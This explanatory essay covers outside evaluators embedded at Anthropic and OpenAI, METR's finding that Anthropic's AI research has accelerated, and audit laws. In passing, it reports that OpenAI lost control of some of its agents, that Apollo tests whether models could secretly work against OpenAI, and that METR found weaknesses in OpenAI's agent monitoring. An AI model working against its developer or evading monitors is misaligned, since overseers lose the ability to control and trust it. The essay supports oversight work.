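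On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He promised to give embedded evaluators access like that of Anthropic's own staff, and Altman promised to do the same. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of a slowdown, and President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as opponents. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

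On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In his second essay, Amodei asked for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

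The essays and the petition were mostly cheap talk, since a company hoping to exploit a rival's pause could have published the same words. OpenAI lost time by pausing, and Meta lost time by delaying. But OpenAI had just lost control of some of its agents, and even a company with no interest in a joint slowdown would want to fix that.

Letting outsiders in can hurt a company more. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Such a reviewer would be a greater burden to a company that is hiding something than to an honest one, as long as the reviewer could see enough to discover what was hidden.

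### Six outsiders at Anthropic

In mid-October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

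Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. The terms followed a dispute, and days earlier Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

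Among Anthropic's evaluators, only METR has the top tier of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, since large banks have whole teams of them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

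How much this matters depends on what the evaluators are looking for. Suppose they can read 5% of the company's internal records, chosen at random. If a hidden project leaves traces in ten records, they have about a 40% chance of reading at least one. If it leaves traces in fifty, the chance is about 92%. A large secret training run would probably leave traces in many more than fifty records, but a decision by a few executives to ignore a safety rule might leave traces in very few.

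### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks, as thezvi describes them, are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
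| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

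thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. The assessors have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another, and can speak only to certain people. None of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar complaints. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still haggling over access that Altman had already promised. Former employees may have grievances, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

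These arrangements can be compared with a public standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed in September. The signatories asked companies to choose independent evaluators, bring in several with different expertise, and protect them from retaliation. They also wanted evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees and to publish their findings and evidence. Companies could redact material only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property and security, and would have limited time to do so. METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to the standard, though it excludes the model designs. OpenAI's arrangement includes a wider variety of evaluators but gives them much less access.

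Both companies chose their own reviewers. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but AI companies give it free access to their models. It could lose that access by offending a company, although its criticism in May did not stop Anthropic from inviting it back.

### How fast is Anthropic moving?

METR's most important finding so far came from a separate project, which began before Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that improvement came from using AI to do the research. It published the results on 5 November.

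METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, also very uncertain, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

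METR's researchers worked with test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to their summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

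METR also explained how its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it might exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is a broader right than it has over METR's embedded team. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

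The finding is awkward for a company whose head had called for a slowdown, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Most of the period METR measured came before Amodei's essay, and a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown may still race while its rivals are racing.

METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Scripps News. Ajeya Cotra of METR also wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to that policy.

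### What could a rival rely on?

Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether it could safely slow down alongside Anthropic. It can learn different things from each source:

| Source | What it can reveal | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and petitions | What leaders and staff say they want | Everyone |
| METR's report on Anthropic's pace | Capabilities and, in outline, actions | METR |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Actions, and compliance with Anthropic's own policies | METR |
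| OpenAI's four assessors | Some actions in training and testing | The assessors |
| White House accord | That each company has promised outside evaluation | Whoever carries out the evaluations |

None of these sources shows what Anthropic would do if OpenAI slowed down. METR's staff may hear a lot about Anthropic's motives while in its offices, but Anthropic's leaders might not know what they would do, and might change their minds.

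OpenAI can be fairly confident that Anthropic has sped up. METR had little reason to invent the finding, and McCandlish agreed with much of it. OpenAI also knows METR's methods firsthand. In October, employees of METR and another research group, Redwood Research, finished a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. Because METR has been tough on both companies, each has more reason to believe what it reports about the other.

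The report also gave OpenAI information it couldn't have got from Anthropic's products. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR included the company's unreleased models. Learning that a close rival is speeding up might encourage OpenAI to cut corners if the two companies have no way to slow down together.

An agreement to slow down would need quicker and more precise measurements. METR's study took eleven weeks. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic could make about 21 weeks' worth of progress in that time. The index can also miss a modest breach. If METR measured a speed of 1.2 times the agreed pace with the same proportional margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.95 to 1.8, so inspectors couldn't tell whether the company had cheated. An embedded team could watch decisions as the company made them, and might notice a forbidden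 training run within days. It would then need permission to warn the rival at once, instead of waiting to publish a report.

Sharing an evaluator also puts companies' secrets at risk. Alaga and Schuett warned that auditors might protect secrets less well than the companies they inspect. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed METR's own systems. METR believed that they had not reached any sensitive information, but an organisation with access to several leading laboratories is an obvious target for spies.

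### Audits that a company cannot refuse

A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can narrow their task when the findings become embarrassing, or decline to renew the arrangement. It has less freedom to do so when a law requires the checks. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. A METR guide for staff at these companies summarises that law and three other sets of rules for them: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice.

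A law that requires every large developer to submit to an audit can also help rivals in a way that separate promises can't, because it makes it common knowledge that all of them must comply. A company that fears looking weak to its investors can blame the law. Antitrust is less of a worry too, because the companies don't have to make any agreement with one another.

But a required audit can still be shallow. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy of its own, and thinks a reluctant company could probably game any requirement for risk reports that lawmakers wrote. Alaga and Schuett, who thought the law should eventually require both tests and pauses, expected companies to lobby for weaker rules and regulators to struggle with terms such as "dangerous capabilities". An audit also doesn't slow anyone down unless the law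 sets a limit for the auditor to check. And 2028 is a long way off at the current pace. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic will make about two more years' worth of progress, at its old rate, before 2028 begins.
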